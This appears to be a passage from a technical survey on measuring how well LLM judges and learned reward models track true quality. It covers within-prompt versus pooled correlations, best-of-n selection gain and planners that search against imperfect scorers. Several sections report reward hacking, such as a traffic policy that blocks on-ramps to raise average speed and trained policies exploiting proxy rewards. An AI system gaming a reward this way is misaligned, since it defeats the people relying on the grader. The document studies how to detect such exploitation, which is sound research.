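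Standard tables don't cover rankings with many ties or with groups of different sizes, but simulation does. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), a benchmark in which agents rank experiments by their expected results, draws 4,000 random rankings for each task and sets the pass threshold at the score that 5% of them exceed. It reports both the number of tasks an agent passes and its average score. A study of a few graders could run the same kind of simulation in seconds.

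In a small comparison, the correlation can depend heavily on a single pair of models. Fetanat had a strong and a weak judge each score four models on code, and had preregistered that a Kendall correlation below 0.5 would count as disagreement. The judges ordered four of the six pairs the same way and one differently, and the strong judge tied the remaining pair. The correlation was therefore 3/√(6 × 5), or 0.548. If the strong judge had given the tied models even slightly different scores, the correlation would have been 0.67 or 0.33, depending on which one it scored higher. Fetanat calls the figure descriptive and does not count it as a pass. On mathematics, with eight models, the lowest correlation between scorers was 0.76, but four of the ten intervals still included 0.5.

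### How differences between prompts inflate a correlation

Suppose several models answer many prompts and a grader scores all the answers. A researcher can pool all the scores into one correlation, calculate a correlation for each prompt and average the results, do the same for each model, or average each model's scores and correlate the averages. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, combined these four groupings with the three coefficients and used each combination to rank 32 automatic metrics of text quality. Changing the grouping altered the rankings more than changing the coefficient did.

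Four answers are enough to show why:

| Prompt | Answer | True quality | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Easy | 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Hard | 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Hard | 4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The pooled Pearson correlation is 0.95, even though the judge scores the worse answer higher on both prompts. The correlation is high because the judge gives higher scores to answers to the easy prompt, which are better, but this doesn't help it choose between two answers to the same prompt. Spearman and Kendall are lower here, at 0.6 and 0.33, but they don't reliably reveal the problem either. With ten such prompts of clearly different difficulty, they would be 0.98 and 0.89, and the judge would still prefer the worse answer to every prompt.

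*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) found a milder version of this in real data. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. Three answers came from Llama-3.3-70B and one from a larger Llama model. The reference was a set of quality scores released with the answers, which Landesberg took as given.

The overall correlation between judge and reference scores was 0.47. The within-prompt correlation, calculated after subtracting each prompt's average from both scores, was 0.27. Choosing the answer the judge scored highest out of the four achieved only 21% of the improvement over a random choice that perfect selection would have achieved.

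Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. The within-prompt part contributes √(0.26 × 0.19) × 0.27, or about 0.06, to the overall correlation of 0.47, and agreement about which prompts had better answers contributes the other 0.41. A judge that scored answers at random around the same prompt averages would still have an overall correlation of about 0.41, but it would be useless for choosing between answers to the same prompt.

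The overall and within-prompt correlations were much closer, at 0.38 and 0.30, on a set of mathematics problems where only 30% of the variation in correctness was between prompts.

The choice of answers also matters. Each prompt had a fifth, deliberately bad answer. Including it raised the overall correlation to 0.82 and the captured gain to 67%, although the judge was no better at choosing among the original four.

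### From correlation to captured gain

Under simple assumptions, the within-prompt correlation equals the share of the possible quality gain that best-of-n selection captures. Suppose the scores and true qualities of the answers to a prompt are normally distributed, each scaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with correlation r. An answer with score s then has an average true quality of r × s. The best-of-n winner has the highest score, so its average quality is r times the average highest score. Perfect selection would achieve an average quality equal to that average highest score, because scores and qualities have the same distribution, so the share captured is r for any n.

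That predicts 27% for the GPT-5 judge, compared with the measured 21%. Landesberg attributes much of the gap to ties. The judge used only about 20 different scores, so 67% of pairs tied and the procedure often had to pick a winner at random.

Landesberg also compared five judges on 500 of the prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Possible gain captured |
|---|---|---|---|
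| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

The within-prompt correlation differs from the captured gain by at most six points for all five judges, while the overall correlation is 11 to 23 points too high. The overall correlation is slightly better at ranking the judges. It puts them in order of the gain they captured, while the within-prompt correlation swaps one neighbouring pair (Spearman 0.9, Kendall 0.8). With five judges, that difference is no reason to prefer either. The within-prompt correlation is preferable because it better predicts how much selection will gain.

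Rescaling the judges' scores does not improve the captured gain. A correction that preserved the order of the scores raised the overall correlations by about 23% on average but lowered the captured gain by only 0.3 points, since the same answers still ranked first.

Asking for direct comparisons sometimes helps. On 7,000 pairs of answers, asking GPT-5 which answer was better cut ties from 60% to 4% and raised the captured gain from 21% to 61%. But when GPT-4.1-mini compared all pairs among four answers, it captured 12% of the gain, compared with 26% with ordinary scores.

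Gao, Hu and colleagues nevertheless recommend the pooled Pearson correlation, because it gave the most repeatable rankings. They split the prompts in half at random, ranked the metrics on each half and compared the rankings. The average agreement was 0.774 for pooled Pearson and 0.768 for within-prompt Pearson, so the within-prompt version, which is the one that matters for selection, is almost as consistent. Kendall on model averages reached only 0.486. In 2024, Frick and colleagues also found that rank correlations over whole models gave almost no information about trained policies.

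### A planner that searches against its scorer

*Goodhart in the Planner* shows what happens when a correlation is computed on data that has little in common with the data an optimiser searches. A cloned policy, which imitates demonstrations, suggests a plan for a simulated robot, and a planner creates 256 noisy variations of it, each 20 steps long. A scorer rates the variations, and the planner averages them with weights proportional to exp(score/λ). The robot executes the first action of the averaged plan, and the process repeats. A low λ applies more optimisation pressure because nearly all the weight goes to the highest-scoring plans.

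The scorers are small neural networks that learned from comparisons of short clips. Crowd workers labelled the clips of a running robot and a hopping robot, and agreed with the true ranking on 73% and 64% of pairs respectively. For a robot arm, a program supplied labels that were right on 86–88% of pairs. Two researchers labelled other sets without knowing the true returns. The planner tested its plans in the real simulator, so it never mispredicted how the robot would move.

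| Task and labels | Cloned policy | Gentle search | Hard search | Hard search, perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running, 2,000 crowd labels | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopping, 2,000 crowd labels | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Opening a drawer, 500 synthetic labels | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Opening a drawer, 300 human labels | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Sliding a plate, 500 synthetic labels | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

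The largest loss was on the drawer-opening task with human labels, where hard search cut the true return by 76% compared with the cloned policy. The cloned policy opened the drawer every time, but hard search left it shut in all 20 runs. On a window-opening task, however, search raised the true return from 295 to between 375 and 392.

Held-out accuracy overstated how well the drawer scorer tracked true return on the planner's proposals. With 500 synthetic labels, the scorer ordered 88% of held-out pairs correctly, which would imply a correlation of about 0.93 if scores and returns were normally distributed. Over the planner's own 256 proposals, the correlation with true return was 0.07. Labelled data can also understate the correlation on proposals. The hopping robot's scorer had a correlation of only 0.08 with the true reward on its labelled data, but 0.66 on the proposals.

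The human-label scorer had the highest held-out accuracy, 0.97, and ties help to explain why it failed. The labeller answered "can't tell" for 55 of the 300 pairs. When the experimenters ordered each of the 300 pairs by true return, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. It succeeded as often when they dropped 55 pairs at random, but never when they kept only the decided pairs, still ordered by true return. The close pairs that the labeller couldn't decide evidently carried the information the planner needed, and accuracy on decided pairs leaves them out.

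### Why the early gain follows the correlation

Let J be a plan's true return and Ĵ its score, and let η = 1/λ be the strength of the search. Raising η by a small amount ε multiplies each plan's weight by about 1 + ε(Ĵ − average Ĵ). Plans that score above average gain weight and the others lose it. The average true return therefore changes by

ε × average of J(Ĵ − average Ĵ) = ε × Cov(J, Ĵ),

with all averages taken under the current weights. The covariance is the Pearson correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations, so it has the same sign as the correlation.

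When the search begins, all the weights are equal, and the relevant correlation r is the one over all the proposals. For small η, the KL divergence from equal weights is about η² times half the variance of the scores. Putting this into the formula gives

early gain ≈ √2 × r × (standard deviation of J) × √KL.

At 0.25 nats, a perfect scorer would gain about 0.71 standard deviations and the drawer scorer about 0.05. *Goodhart in the Planner* found that the predicted slope was within 6% of the measured slope in 11 of 13 settings.

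As η grows, the weights concentrate on the highest-scoring outputs, and whether the average true return rises or falls depends only on the correlation under these new weights. The return stops rising when that correlation reaches zero and falls once it is negative. This can happen even when the starting correlation is high. In the five-output example, proxy A's correlation with the true reward is 0.93 over the starting policy's outputs but negative among the three outputs it scores highest.

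The derivation applies to language models as well as robots, because the ideal solution to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty weights the starting policy's outputs in the same exponential way. The correlation to measure is therefore again the one among answers to the same prompt, first on the starting policy's answers and later on those the policy has come to favour. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) likewise argues that accuracy among high-reward answers determines how well training works, and tests rubrics separately on high- and low-reward answers.

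The correlation over proposals does not explain every loss. On the plate task, the chosen plans still had a higher true return over their 20 steps than the average proposal. The loss came from what happened beyond those steps and from replanning after every action.

### Checking the scorer where the search will go

*Goodhart in the Planner* also tested a remedy based on its result. Before deployment, someone picks the better proposal in each of 100 pairs generated by the planner. If the scorer agrees on a share c of the pairs, the estimated correlation is sin(180° × (c − ½)). The planner searches less when this correlation is low and not at all when it is zero or negative. When true return was used to rank the pairs, the planner kept 86–94% of the cloned policy's return on the drawer and plate tasks.

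Ties were again a problem when people did the ranking. Two people called about 70% of the pairs ties, and the clear pairs that remained made the scorer look better than it was. With one person's rankings, the planner relied on the human-label scorer and opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. After a correction for the share of ties, it succeeded in all 10.

A correlation measured before training is a better guide to the start of optimisation than to its end. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from traffic control. In ordinary driving, higher average speeds go with shorter journeys. But a policy that optimised average speed made its cars block the on-ramps, which kept motorway traffic fast while other drivers waited indefinitely.

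They also prove how far a starting correlation of r can be trusted. With both gains measured in standard deviations under the starting policy,

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)),

where χ² is the χ² divergence between the behaviour of the new policy and the old one. With r = 0.9, a policy at a χ² of 0.25 needs a proxy gain above 0.22 before the theorem guarantees any true improvement. At a χ² of 4, it needs 0.87.

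A positive correlation after training doesn't rule out exploitation either. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) calculated Pearson correlations over 30 episodes from early and fully trained policies. The correlations were lower for the trained policies but still positive in three of the four environments tested, even though those policies were exploiting the proxy. The coefficient subtracts the mean of each reward, so it can't show that the mean true reward has fallen. Episodes may also differ in difficulty, which would inflate the correlation as differences between prompts do.

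### A hackability index that nobody could test

Fetanat designed the hackability index as an early warning of exploitation. It combined changes in the randomness of the policy's outputs, their length, and the KL divergence from the starting model over the first 500 training steps. The preregistered test covered ten training runs, five on mathematics and five on code, and required a minimum Spearman correlation between the index and the final gap between proxy and gold reward.

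The recorded gap was exactly zero in the three code runs that had trained on the broken test program's scores, and in no other code run. Fetanat treats these zeros as a sign of the fault rather than as measurements, and so gives no verdict on the index.

With three false zeros among ten values, the Spearman correlation depends heavily on which runs are affected. Suppose the index ranked all ten runs perfectly and the seven other gaps were above zero. The correlation would be 0.99 if the three faulty runs really had the smallest gaps, but −0.30 if they had the largest. Dropping the faulty runs would leave only seven and change the test Fetanat had registered, so the only remedy is to retrain them.

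### Matching the statistic to the question

Landesberg accepts overall correlations for comparing whole models and objects only to using them to justify choices between answers to one prompt. Other uses of correlation in measuring exploitability also need a statistic that matches the comparison being made. Whichever statistic a study reports, readers also need the number of items, how ties were handled and the result expected by chance.

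| Question | Statistic | Items it should cover |
|---|---|---|
| Will the grader pick good answers in best-of-n? | Share of the possible gain captured, with the tie rate | Answers to the same prompt from the policy in use |
| Will a little optimisation help? | Within-prompt Pearson correlation | The starting policy's outputs |
| Will more optimisation hurt? | The same correlation, measured again | Outputs the optimiser now favours |
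| Does a measure recover an intended ordering? | Kendall, or Spearman if large misplacements matter most | Graders, preferably ten or more |
| Does a measure predict how much quality training will lose? | Pearson or r², with the sign and a plot | Graders of similar strength, each used in training |
| Which flaw will a policy exploit? | AUROC, and how often the top-ranked flaw comes first | Error patterns within one run |
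| Are the scores themselves accurate? | Average absolute error | Outputs like those the grader will score |
| Which model is better overall? | Rank correlation of average scores | Whole models |
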